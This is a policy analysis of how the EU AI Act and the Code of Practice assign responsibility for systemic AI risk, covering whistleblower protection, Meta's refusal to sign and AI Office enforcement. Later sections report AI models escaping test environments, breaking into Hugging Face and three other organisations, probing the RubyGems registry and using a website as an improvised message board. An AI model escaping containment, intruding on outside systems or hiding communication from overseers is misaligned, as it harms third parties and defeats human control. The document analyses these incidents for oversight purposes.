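Under the Directive, a private employer with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel. It must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. An employee may also go directly to an authority. The law protects public disclosure in narrower circumstances, such as when an authority has failed to act in time or the public faces imminent danger. If an employer takes action against someone who made a protected report, it must prove that it did so for another reason.

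Contracts cannot remove these rights. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported in 2024 that eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind had complained that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns.

The Directive protects people who report breaches of law, and they need only reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true. An employee who thinks a model is dangerous, but has no reason to think the company has broken the AI Act, may not qualify. The Code's indicator on retaliation is broader in this respect because it covers information about systemic risks whether or not anyone has broken the law, but it is unclear whether it covers someone who goes to the press instead of an authority.

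Geography also limits the Directive's protection. The Directive clearly covers Mistral's staff in France and employees of OpenAI Ireland, though OpenAI Ireland needs its own internal reporting channel only if it has at least 50 workers. Most people who build frontier models for the large signatories work in the United States or, at Google DeepMind, in London. EU law probably gives them little practical protection against dismissal, even when the model they worry about is sold in the EU. California's SB 53 protects some of the American staff, mainly those who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents and report a serious danger to an authority or to someone in the company who can act on it.

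The chairs of the Code's safety chapter considered existing protections inadequate and recommended a dedicated reporting channel at the AI Office. They wanted people who used the channel to have the same rights as those who report to national authorities, including deadlines for a response and clear rules on trade secrets. The AI Office has since opened a whistleblower tool.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

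In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that he was worried that AI was being developed unsafely and that people underestimated what it can do.

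Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested. Giving up the shares makes it less likely that he was acting out of self-interest, though he still held equity in OpenAI, a competitor. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners or "skip steps in the oversight process".

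His resignation is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic's division of responsibilities had failed. It more strongly suggests that an insider, with only four months of experience to judge from, did not expect the division to hold under more pressure.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger was speaking for himself, not the company. His reply suggests that senior staff at Anthropic have some freedom to criticise it in public, which is one of the things Measure 8.3 is meant to encourage. It also makes Coxon's warning harder to dismiss as a newcomer's opinion.

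### David Robinson's departure from OpenAI

David Robinson's criticism of OpenAI is closer to the subject of Commitment 8. He spent three and a half years at the company and wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he argued that rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He blamed the company's culture and did not think another rule would solve the problem.

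Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes Robinson as saying that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error". He thought the consequences of the inevitable failures were growing more serious as the models became more capable, and cited OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing. He also described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices. OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

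Robinson's account deserves more weight than Coxon's on this point, because someone who writes launch reports is well placed to notice when testers run out of time. OpenAI can point to its training pauses and to GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had declined to release days before the essay appeared. Both accounts could be true, since a company may stop a launch when a model clearly fails its tests and still leave too little time to look for less obvious problems.

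### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the same time, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and alignment. They believe OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI told NPR that each had broken its policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator.

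Korbak was the technical contact for the investigation by METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, into the Hugging Face hack. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups, and he denied sharing the company's intellectual property. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the researchers said in their letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

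Wang's case differs because OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She replied that she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it. OpenAI also shared an internal memo in which a research leader "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations and wrote that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

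The public evidence does not establish why OpenAI dismissed them. A developer has good reason to protect details of its security, and Wang does not dispute that she had access to the inbox. But Korbak and Balesni's jobs involved contact with outside safety groups, and a company that wants to discourage such contact could easily call it a breach of confidentiality. Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, but in November OpenAI chose METR as one of its embedded assessors.

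Neither the EU Directive nor the Code's indicator on retaliation clearly covers this kind of case, because METR is not a public authority. The broader indicator about challenging decisions does apply. The three researchers warned that their dismissal was discouraging former colleagues from speaking up. That could be true even if OpenAI had good grounds, because those colleagues can see who lost their jobs but can't see the evidence. OpenAI could reduce this effect by giving each researcher written reasons and letting the board's Safety and Security Committee review the files. The committee could check whether OpenAI had treated other employees the same way when they mishandled similar information.

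### What a resignation can show

A resignation by someone with inside knowledge rarely shows whether any assigned responsibility went unmet, or which one. Coxon objected mainly to the race between companies, which Anthropic could not stop however well it divided roles internally.

Resignation counts are also a poor way to compare companies. Large companies lose more people, employees with valuable unvested shares have a reason to delay leaving, and those who leave quietly do not appear in the press. A company may have no public resignations because its culture is healthy or because confidentiality agreements stop former employees from speaking.

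Several departures from the same kind of work are more informative than one. In August 2024, Fortune (2024) listed eight recent departures among OpenAI's researchers on the safety of future, highly capable AI, after the two leaders of its "superalignment" team had resigned in May. One of those leaders, Jan Leike, said that safety had increasingly taken a backseat. Such a cluster suggests that a team lacked resources or influence. It also creates a new problem under Measure 8.2, because fewer people with less knowledge have to do the same job. After such losses, a board should check whether its monitor can still do the work.

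The most useful evidence for judging an assignment of responsibility is usually what happened before the person left. If Robinson warned the Safety Advisory Group that a launch date left too little time for testing, OpenAI's records should contain the warning, the group's response and the name of whoever made the final decision. If they contain no warning, the AI Office could ask Robinson whether he gave one, and to whom.

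## How Meta and other non-signatories must show compliance

A developer that refused to sign the Code has the same duties under Article 55 as signatories such as OpenAI and Google once it places a model with systemic risk on the EU market. But it cannot use the Code as evidence that it meets those duties. It has to explain its own arrangements, including who manages the risks, and the Commission decides whether they are good enough.

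Meta, the most prominent non-signatory, has publicly assigned risk ownership more clearly than several signatories. But it has not shown that anyone independent of its model development monitors the risks.

### "Alternative adequate means"

The last sentence of Article 55(2) requires a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard to "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). The Article does not define "adequate", prescribe a format or set a deadline.

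A non-signatory's means of compliance must be adequate for the four duties in Article 55, but they do not have to reproduce the Code. A non-signatory therefore does not infringe the Act merely because its board has no risk committee.

The AI Act puts the burden of proof on non-signatories, which "shall demonstrate" their means of compliance. A non-signatory therefore arguably infringes the Act if it refuses to explain how it manages its risks, even if it manages them well.

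### What the Commission expects

The European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* on 18 July 2025. They describe how the officials who enforce the Act intend to treat companies that do not sign the Code, though the guidelines are not legislation.

The European Commission (2025) expects a non-signatory to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they ensure compliance. It suggests a gap analysis, which compares the provider's measures with those in a code that the authorities have found adequate. This is only an example, so a provider may explain its compliance in another way. But officials know the Code well, and a company that ignores it will probably have to answer the same questions later.

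Non-signatories may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models so that the AI Office can evaluate them. The Commission says it will understand less about how these companies comply, so it expects to need more detail from them, including about changes to a model after release. For signatories, it will concentrate on whether they keep to the Code. A non-signatory therefore needs someone who can answer these requests and arrange access without first negotiating with the research team.

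The guidelines also allow the AI Office to consider whether a provider has implemented relevant technical standards when it assesses compliance, "including with respect to measures related to cybersecurity, accountability, and governance processes". Article 55 does not mention accountability or governance, but the European Commission evidently regards them as part of what it assesses, for both signatories and non-signatories. An official can rely on this passage to ask Meta who is responsible for systemic risk.

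The Code's deadlines for confirming and submitting a Framework do not bind non-signatories, but the Commission expects proactive reporting from every provider of a model with systemic risk and encourages informal contact during training. A company would be wise to send its comparison of its own measures with the Code's before release, while it can still change its safeguards if the Commission objects.

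### What equivalence means for responsibility

A non-signatory does not have to adopt the four roles in Measure 8.1, but each duty in Article 55 requires someone with enough authority to carry it out. Evaluating a model requires computing power and access to versions without safeguards. Reducing its risks may involve delaying a launch, and protecting its weights may involve restricting the researchers who work with them.

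Someone at the company must also hear about serious incidents quickly and have the authority to report them to the AI Office, even if the news would embarrass the company in the week of a launch. The Commission counts serious cybersecurity breaches as incidents, including the theft of a model's weights or a model copying its own weights out of the company.

Independence is harder to derive from Article 55, which does not require it. The best argument for it is that the Commission has to judge whether the provider's account is reliable, and a risk assessment is less convincing if everyone who worked on it wanted the model released. A company can address this concern without adopting the Code's structure, for example by giving outsiders some of the work that the Code gives to an executive.

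Suppose that Halden, the hypothetical developer from earlier sections, had not signed the Code and had neither a chief risk officer nor an internal audit department. Its comparison might look like this:

| Responsibility | Standard arrangement in the Code | What Halden does | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk oversight | A board committee or suitable independent body | The full board discusses systemic risk every quarter, and the outside directors then meet without the chief executive | No director has to follow the subject between meetings |
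| Risk ownership | Executives who run research and products, with managers below them | The same | None |
| Risk support and monitoring | An executive who runs neither research nor products | An outside evaluator repeats the main tests, can order another round, and reports to the outside directors before release | The evaluator does not see daily decisions about training |
| Risk assurance | An internal audit function, with outside reviewers as appropriate | An audit firm checks twice a year whether staff followed the procedures, and reports to the outside directors | The firm cannot judge the quality of the tests |

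This arrangement could be adequate because someone without a stake in the launch examines the model and reports to directors who can act. It would be much weaker if the chief scientist could dismiss the evaluator, or if Halden provided most of the evaluator's income. Halden should therefore attach the contract, the evaluator's latest report and, ideally, a record of a time the evaluator ordered more tests.

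The last column should contain some gaps. A gap is not necessarily a breach, and a company that admits one can explain why the gap matters little or when it plans to close it.

### Why Meta refused to sign

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced Meta's refusal to sign the Code the same day the Commission published its guidelines. Kroet (2025) quotes him as saying that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". His main objections were that the Code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Meta also shared other businesses' concerns about "over-reach", according to a Reuters report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Kaplan objected to the Code in general and did not single out Commitment 8.

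Meta does not appear to have changed its position. It was not on the European Commission's list of signatories to the general-purpose Code in September 2026. The Commission does list it as a signatory to a different code, on the transparency of AI-generated content, which Meta signed in July 2026. That code supports Article 50 of the Act, which is about marking and labelling AI output, so Meta could sign it without contradicting its refusal of the general-purpose Code (PPC Land, 2026).

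The number of regulators involved may explain the two decisions. A company that stays outside the content code has to convince market surveillance authorities in different member states that its own methods are adequate. Staying outside the general-purpose code is easier because the company has to convince only the Commission.

### Muse in the EU

Meta's refusal to sign matters for Commitment 8 because the company has brought at least one of its newest models to Europe. Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced on 7 December that its personal AI agent, Muse, was available in the EU. Faisal (2026) reported in *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent Across the EU* that the agent runs on Muse Spark. Meta introduced that model in April. Reports of the launch do not make clear which other Muse models Meta offers in the EU.

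Under recital 97 of the AI Act, a developer that builds its own model into a product and offers that product on the market has also placed the model on the market. Muse Spark came out after 2 August 2025, so it does not qualify for the extension to August 2027 that older models receive.

It is less certain whether Muse Spark poses systemic risk as the Act defines it. Meta published a safety and preparedness report for the model alongside its updated safety policy, as *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced, so it would have difficulty arguing that the model is far from the frontier. The rest of this section assumes that Article 55 applies.

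The agent is also a good test of how Meta divides responsibility. GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls* (2026) describes how Muse works through tasks across a user's connected accounts, while the user chooses what it may read and approves emails or purchases. These controls protect individual users. But Meta's own policy also calls for a new preparedness report if new tools materially increase an existing model's capabilities in the risk areas the policy covers. The AI Office could ask Meta who decided whether the agent's tools did so.

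### Who decides at Meta

Meta published version 2 of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the newest known version, in April 2026. Meta's earlier framework, version 1.1, referred to "senior decision-makers" in a central review process. Version 2 keeps that phrase but gives the main decisions to the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk.

The two officers first assign the model a risk level of "moderate or lower", "high" or "critical", based on tests that usually take place before Meta adds safeguards. Meta may deploy a high-risk or critical model only if its safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. After Meta's teams have reviewed the remaining risk, either the Chief AI Officer or the Director decides whether to request more tests, require more safeguards or approve deployment.

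Elsewhere in the framework, Meta says that deployment happens with the Chief AI Officer's approval. The earlier wording would let the Director approve a model alone, but this wording would not. Meta probably means that the Chief AI Officer has final authority and may delegate some decisions to the Director. A gap analysis should clarify this so that officials know whose approval to look for.

Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) reports that Alexandr Wang was Meta's Chief AI Officer when Muse Spark came out and also headed Meta Superintelligence Labs, which built the model. This makes him a suitable risk owner in the Code's sense, since he can change the work that creates the risk. It also means that he both approves the model and is responsible for building it.

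The Director cannot easily provide the missing independence, because the Director reports to the Chief AI Officer. If one of Meta's models narrowly passed a hacking test, as Halden's did in the first round, only the Chief AI Officer, who heads the group that built the model, and the Director would have express authority under the framework to request more tests before deployment.

The comparison for Meta, based on its framework, is as follows:

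| Responsibility | What Meta has made public | How it compares with the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Risk oversight | The board oversees product and regulatory compliance | Not shown: Meta mentions the board as a whole, without assigning systemic risk to a committee |
| Risk ownership | The Chief AI Officer oversees risk assessment and mitigation; the Director carries them out | A close match at the top; managers for particular risks are not public |
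| Risk support and monitoring | An "internal governance function" reviews risk management and oversees compliance by product teams | In part: Meta does not say which executive leads it |
| Risk assurance | The same function's periodic reviews | In part: Meta does not say who receives the results |

#### The internal governance function

To show independence, Meta can best point to its internal governance function, which it says has enough access and resources to do its job. If this team reports to an executive outside AI development, such as the general counsel, it could do much of a monitor's work. But the team reviews Meta's practices only "periodically" and has no power under the framework to delay a model. If it also provided the assurance, it would be checking its own monitoring.

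Meta could close most of the gap without signing the Code. It could let the head of this function see test results as they arrive, order further tests, and go directly to the independent directors on the board's audit committee. An outside reviewer could then provide the assurance. Access to independent directors would be especially valuable at Meta because Mark Zuckerberg is both chief executive and controlling shareholder, so managers would find it hard to overrule him.

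#### Resources and complaints

Meta is more specific about resources than most signatories are in public. Its Chief AI Officer has to give the Director enough people, money and computing power for state-of-the-art risk assessment and mitigation. This arrangement is weak because the same officer may need that computing power to train models. Under Measure 8.2, the management body would oversee the allocation.

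Meta is also developing a procedure for employees to report breaches of the framework or serious dangers to the public, anonymously if they wish and with protection from retaliation. All reports will ultimately go to the internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director. Staff are most likely to question the decisions of the Chief AI Officer and the Director, so a complaint about either of them should go to someone else.

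#### Risks outside the framework

Meta's framework focuses on chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, and loss of control. The Code's main categories also include harmful manipulation and radiological and nuclear threats. Meta leaves out gradual harms that people could still remedy, and says other safety processes deal with them.

Some of these harms could still be systemic risks under Article 3(65), which covers serious effects on fundamental rights or society as a whole. Meta may have good processes for them, but the two officers in this framework are not necessarily responsible for them. Meta's gap analysis would have to cover those risks too.

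### Does the Code go beyond the Act?

Kaplan's objection has some merit when applied to Commitment 8, because legislators included management responsibilities in the rules for high-risk AI systems but not in Article 55.

The Code is voluntary, as the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025) stresses, so it may go further than the Act without legally binding Meta. But according to the think tank interface, the Code also indicates how the Commission will probably interpret the Act. A company that refuses to sign therefore still has good reason to compare its practices with the Code.

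Some lawyers already expect the Code to have this wider effect. The AI Office began sending formal requests for information in August 2026, though the EU's technology commissioner did not tell Euractiv which companies received them. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, concludes that the office expects companies to have signed the Code or to comply with "its three chapters another way". If the AI Office applied that standard, Kaplan would have a strong complaint, because Article 55(2) requires adequate means of complying with the Act, not the Code's chapters.

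A better reply to Kaplan is that rules about responsibility are part of carrying out Article 55, not a separate subject that the Code's drafters added. A company cannot assess and reduce risks, or report incidents without undue delay, unless particular people have the job and the power to do it. As interface points out, the Act was deliberately broad and left the practical detail to later documents.

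This reply is convincing on risk ownership, and Meta seems to accept it in practice, since its framework assigns the work to two officers. It is also fairly strong on monitoring, because people with an interest in a launch tend to underestimate its risks. But it does not establish that Article 55 requires a specific committee or an internal audit department. Those are sensible ways to organise a large company, and the Code lets signatories justify alternatives.

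The Commission should therefore not treat a missing Code role as an infringement in itself. It would have a much stronger case if it could show that the missing role contributed to a bad risk assessment, for example because nobody independent questioned a test that was too easy.

Kaplan's complaint about legal uncertainty is partly justified, because Measure 8.1 leaves important words undefined. But the test for non-signatories, "alternative adequate means", is at least as vague and carries no presumption of compliance. By not signing, Meta still faces legal uncertainty but keeps more freedom over how it organises itself.

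Some of the Act's supporters worried instead that the Code would weaken the law. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's negotiators on the Act, told IAPP that providers had "obtained important concessions" during the drafting and so had no excuse not to uphold it.

### Chinese and other non-signatories

Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed the Code by early 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and none was on the Commission's list of signatories in September. Each has to show alternative adequate means of compliance if it places a model with systemic risk on the EU market. The list does not show whether any of them has done so, or who inside these companies is responsible for systemic risk.

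Many leading Chinese models have downloadable weights. The Act exempts free and open-source models from some duties, but not if they have systemic risk. A Chinese developer of such a model would also need an authorised representative in the EU. The representative would have to verify compliance, so it would have reason to ask for the same comparison of responsibilities that the AI Office asks for.

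Not signing the Code doesn't prove that a developer governs risk poorly. G42 is not on the signatory list, yet SaferAI's study rated it above OpenAI for risk governance, although SaferAI had helped write G42's framework. Officials should judge a non-signatory by who manages its systemic risk and what power those people have.

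## How the AI Office checks who is responsible

The AI Office has supervised the developers of the most advanced models since August 2025, at first through informal exchanges and, since 2 August 2026, with formal powers. Its known inquiries concern security, outside testing, monitoring after release, and models that escaped from test environments. As of early December 2026, there is no known public finding on whether any company has properly assigned responsibility for systemic risk.

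The AI Office may have privately examined how signatories assign responsibility. It receives signatories' unredacted Frameworks, can ask who made a decision, and must keep the answers confidential. The Commission's October 2026 study of Commitment 8 suggests what officials may look for.

### The first year

In its first year of supervision, the AI Office could not compel providers to show how they complied with Article 55. It relied on the information they sent and on technical compliance dialogues, which are informal exchanges with providers about how they meet their duties. In an FAQ on the AI Act, the European Commission describes these dialogues as a "first tool of choice". It expects to continue and perhaps intensify them, and to use its formal powers where the dialogues are not enough.

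Dialogue suits questions about responsibility because a company can fix a problem without anyone having to decide whether it broke the law. If an official reads in a Framework that the chief scientist monitors systemic risk, they can point out the problem, and the company can reassign the task within weeks. But outsiders would learn almost nothing, since they would see at most a new sentence in the Framework.

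Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, remembers supervision in this period as very cooperative. Officials and companies may have solved problems together, or officials may have avoided the difficult questions. An outsider can't tell which without records of the dialogues.

The AI Office also convened a taskforce of the Code's signatories. There is no known public account of a taskforce meeting on Commitment 8. Such a meeting could help companies agree on, for example, what counts as an "independent body", but few would describe weaknesses in their own arrangements in front of competitors.

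### What each power could reveal

The AI Office's formal powers are in Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act, with fines under Article 101. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes these powers as steps that escalate from asking for documents to restricting a model.

#### Requests for information

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documents a provider must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. For Commitment 8, this could include committee minutes, job descriptions, reporting lines and dated test results.

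Article 101 separately allows the Commission to fine a developer for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading reply to a request for information. Suppose Halden, the hypothetical developer, tells the AI Office that its chief risk officer monitors systemic risk, although the post has been empty since the spring. The Commission could fine Halden for that answer without proving that Article 55 requires a monitor. A request for information is therefore the most direct legal check on whether an assignment written in the Framework exists in practice.

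Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, advises providers to make clear who within the company is responsible for answering requests, and to have the answers reviewed by lawyers and checked for accuracy. The monitor should also see the draft reply, because a lawyer who knows only the Framework may describe an arrangement that the company no longer follows.

#### Evaluations

Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself if a provider's information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* contains the detailed rules on technical access, the choice of experts and a provider's right to comment on preliminary findings. These rules have been in force since 10 August 2026.

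Evaluating a model can expose poor monitoring, though it does not directly show who is in charge. If Halden reported that its model solved 11 of 20 hacking exercises and the AI Office's experts get it to solve 15, somebody at Halden accepted a weak test. The AI Office can then ask who accepted it and whether anyone independent looked at it first.

#### Measures and binding commitments

Under Article 93, the Commission can request mitigation measures if an evaluation has raised serious concern about a systemic risk. In an extreme case, it can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Code's definition of mitigation includes governance, so the Commission could arguably request a separate monitor. A provider might reply that the Code's definition does not determine what "mitigation" means in the Act.

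The AI Office and the provider could avoid this dispute by negotiating. Before requesting measures, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue, in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes legally binding. As Christoph explains, companies settle EU competition cases in a similar way, without a formal finding that they broke the law, by promising to change their behaviour. A promise to appoint an independent monitor by a certain date would suit this procedure because officials could easily check whether the company had kept it.

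#### Fines

The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed amount matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet. Article 101 also applies the 3% limit to refusing information or access, although Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for those failures.

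The Commission can fine a provider only if it acted intentionally or negligently, and records of responsibility can help either side. A written warning that executives ignored would help the Commission prove negligence, while a note showing that an independent monitor had examined a test and had good reasons to accept it would help the company. Companies may therefore be tempted to write down fewer objections, but a signatory that did so would have trouble showing that it keeps the records of key decisions required by Measure 10.1.

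To learn how an assignment of responsibility works in practice, the AI Office depends on documents, access to models and people who are willing to talk. Articles 91 to 93 do not allow its officials to search a company's offices or compel an employee to give an interview.

### The requests of August and October 2026

According to Mätzler, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, titled "Simple request for information". The title probably comes from EU competition law, in which the Commission often begins with a simple request and can follow it with a binding decision. Euractiv describes a similar sequence under the AI Act, in which the Commission can send a further request if a company does not answer, and a fine may follow.

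#### Who received them

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received safety questions. The Commission left out others because it had already been in close dialogue with them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them, so it remains unconfirmed which developers received the questions in August.

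A separate set of questions on copyright went to more than 30 companies. This probably explains why Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that the EU had approached dozens of companies. A request in August therefore did not necessarily mean that the AI Office suspected a company of managing systemic risk badly. A company that received no safety questions may already have answered them.

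#### What the Commission asked

Mätzler writes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Virkkunen described the topics to Euractiv and in two speeches in October. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) summarises the speeches. The right-hand column gives possible links between each topic and Commitment 8.

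| Topic | What a good answer would reveal about responsibility |
|---|---|
| Protecting models from theft by people or by AI, and running them in environments they cannot escape | Who is in charge of security and test environments, and whether researchers can override that person |
| Access for outside evaluators | Who decides what outsiders may test, and when |
| Handling safety recommendations from outside | Whether findings reach the board or stop with the team they criticise |
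| Monitoring how people use a released model | Who watches for misuse, and who can restrict the model |

None of these topics directly concerns how companies divide responsibility. A company could answer every question by describing its software and procedures without naming an executive. Virkkunen gave only an outline, so the requests may include direct questions about Commitment 8, but she said nothing in public to suggest that assigning roles was a priority.

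#### The follow-up to OpenAI and Anthropic

In October the AI Office sent further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission has confirmed both recipients in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Office asked the companies about every time their models had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices.

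Of the known requests, the question about changes comes closest to Commitment 8. If either company had moved responsibility for test environments to another executive, or given someone outside research the power to stop a test, its answer should say so. If it had changed only its software, the AI Office could ask whether the people in charge had contributed to the problem.

The Next Web, citing Euronews, reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office found the documents insufficient. This is the clearest public example of officials moving from dialogue to using formal powers, as the Commission had said they would.

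The Commission may open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026) reported on 6 December that it was preparing investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The case reportedly concerns whether the companies adequately assessed risks during internal research, so the Commission could easily ask who was responsible for that assessment.

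### The Hugging Face incident as a test

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into part of the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI publicly took responsibility five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

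#### Who had to manage it

If a failure occurs during testing, the executive who runs the research would normally be the risk owner in charge of the response. The monitor should check that the owner's account is complete and that the response works. The board committee should hear from both the owner and the monitor. Internal audit should later examine why the controls failed.

Since OpenAI has not named that executive, outsiders cannot tell who led the response. The incident also raises a difficulty particular to OpenAI, because OpenAI Ireland is the provider with the legal duty to report, while the people who ran the test presumably worked elsewhere in the group. Someone has to be responsible for telling OpenAI Ireland what happened.

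Under Measure 9.3, a signatory sends the AI Office an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. Suppose engineers at Halden, a signatory, recognise their model in an attack on a Monday but don't tell the responsible executive until Friday. The executive then has one day left to report, because the company arguably learned of the model's involvement when its engineers did.

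#### How the AI Office learned of it

OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office itself, as Henning, in *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, confirms. The timing is less certain. An unsigned article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, quotes a Commission official as saying on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission of their incidents before these became public. (Anthropic's incident was similar: a Claude model reached the internet during testing and gained access to three outside organisations.)

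If the quotation is accurate, somebody at OpenAI had the authority to give a regulator bad news quickly. This is good evidence that the company had a working route to the AI Office, at least once it knew what had happened. The quotation is no evidence that OpenAI noticed the escape in time, and to judge that, the AI Office would need to know when someone at OpenAI first saw signs of it and the name of the first person who could have acted on them.

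Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, points out that a company may be able to recognise bad behaviour in the record of a single run but have no practical way of raising the alarm across millions of runs. Having an executive who monitors risk is of little use if the warning stays in a log that nobody reads.

#### The incidents OpenAI did not report

Henning writes that OpenAI did not formally report two other incidents. In one, independent security researchers revealed in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks, and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws. In the other incident, agents had used a German-language website as an improvised message board.

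Neither omission necessarily breaches the Act, which is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. Henning suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty narrowly. For Commitment 8, it is more useful to ask whether anyone at OpenAI made a decision about reporting. If an executive considered the RubyGems incident and concluded that it was not serious, the AI Office can examine the reasons. If nobody responsible for making that judgment heard about the incident, OpenAI has a gap in its assignment of responsibility, even if the conclusion would have been the same.

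In September, OpenAI announced an internal framework for faster incident reporting. The AI Office should check whether the framework makes a specific person responsible for deciding what to report, and whether that person works outside the team whose model caused the incident.

#### Whether the Act covers internal testing

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Küsters concludes from this that the Hugging Face incident probably falls outside the reporting duty. Lawfare's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* reaches the opposite conclusion but warns that the duty may not cover future incidents.

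The Commission has two good arguments against applying the exemption. First, the exemption is difficult to apply to a model that is already on sale, even if the company is also testing it internally. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of the models involved was Sol, OpenAI's flagship. Second, Article 55 expressly covers systemic risks that come from a model's development, which would make little sense if everything before release were exempt.

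For a model that has never been released, the companies have the stronger case on the wording. The AI Office might then be able to ask who approved a release but not who was in charge of the test before it. That would be a serious limit, because some of the most important decisions, such as whether a model may have internet access, are now made well before release. The Code also covers a model's development, so a signatory that refused to answer would be departing from its commitments. But signing is voluntary, and the Commission would still need to base any fine on a legal duty.

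### Information from employees, customers and experts

A company's documents may show a sound division of responsibilities that its staff know to be fictional. The AI Office has opened several channels through which people can tell it so. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes three and promises to treat reports confidentially:

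| Channel | Who can use it | What it could add |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower Tool | People who work with providers of AI systems or general-purpose models | Who really makes decisions, and whether a monitor has been overruled |
| Channel for downstream providers | Companies that build AI systems on someone else's model | Whether the model's provider responds to reports of danger, and who responds |
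| Complaint Tool | Any person or organisation | Alleged infringements by providers of AI systems that the AI Office supervises |

The Whistleblower Tool is the AI Office's most valuable way of checking Commitment 8, and its oldest. Uuk, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter*, reported its launch in December 2025, eight months before the Commission could compel companies to answer its questions. If an employee reports, for example, that the chief scientist has been doing the chief risk officer's job, officials know exactly what to request under Article 91. But the tool does not solve the problem of protecting staff outside the EU.

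Customers see less of a company's internal organisation, but they can notice its effects. If a bank warns a developer that the developer's model keeps ignoring restrictions and gets three answers from three departments, the developer may have no one clearly responsible for that risk. One such complaint would prove little, but ten similar ones would give the AI Office reason to ask the developer who is responsible.

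The Complaint Tool is the least suited to checking who is responsible, because it is for complaints about AI systems. A member of the public who complains about a chatbot is unlikely to know anything about the board committee that oversees its risks.

#### The Scientific Panel

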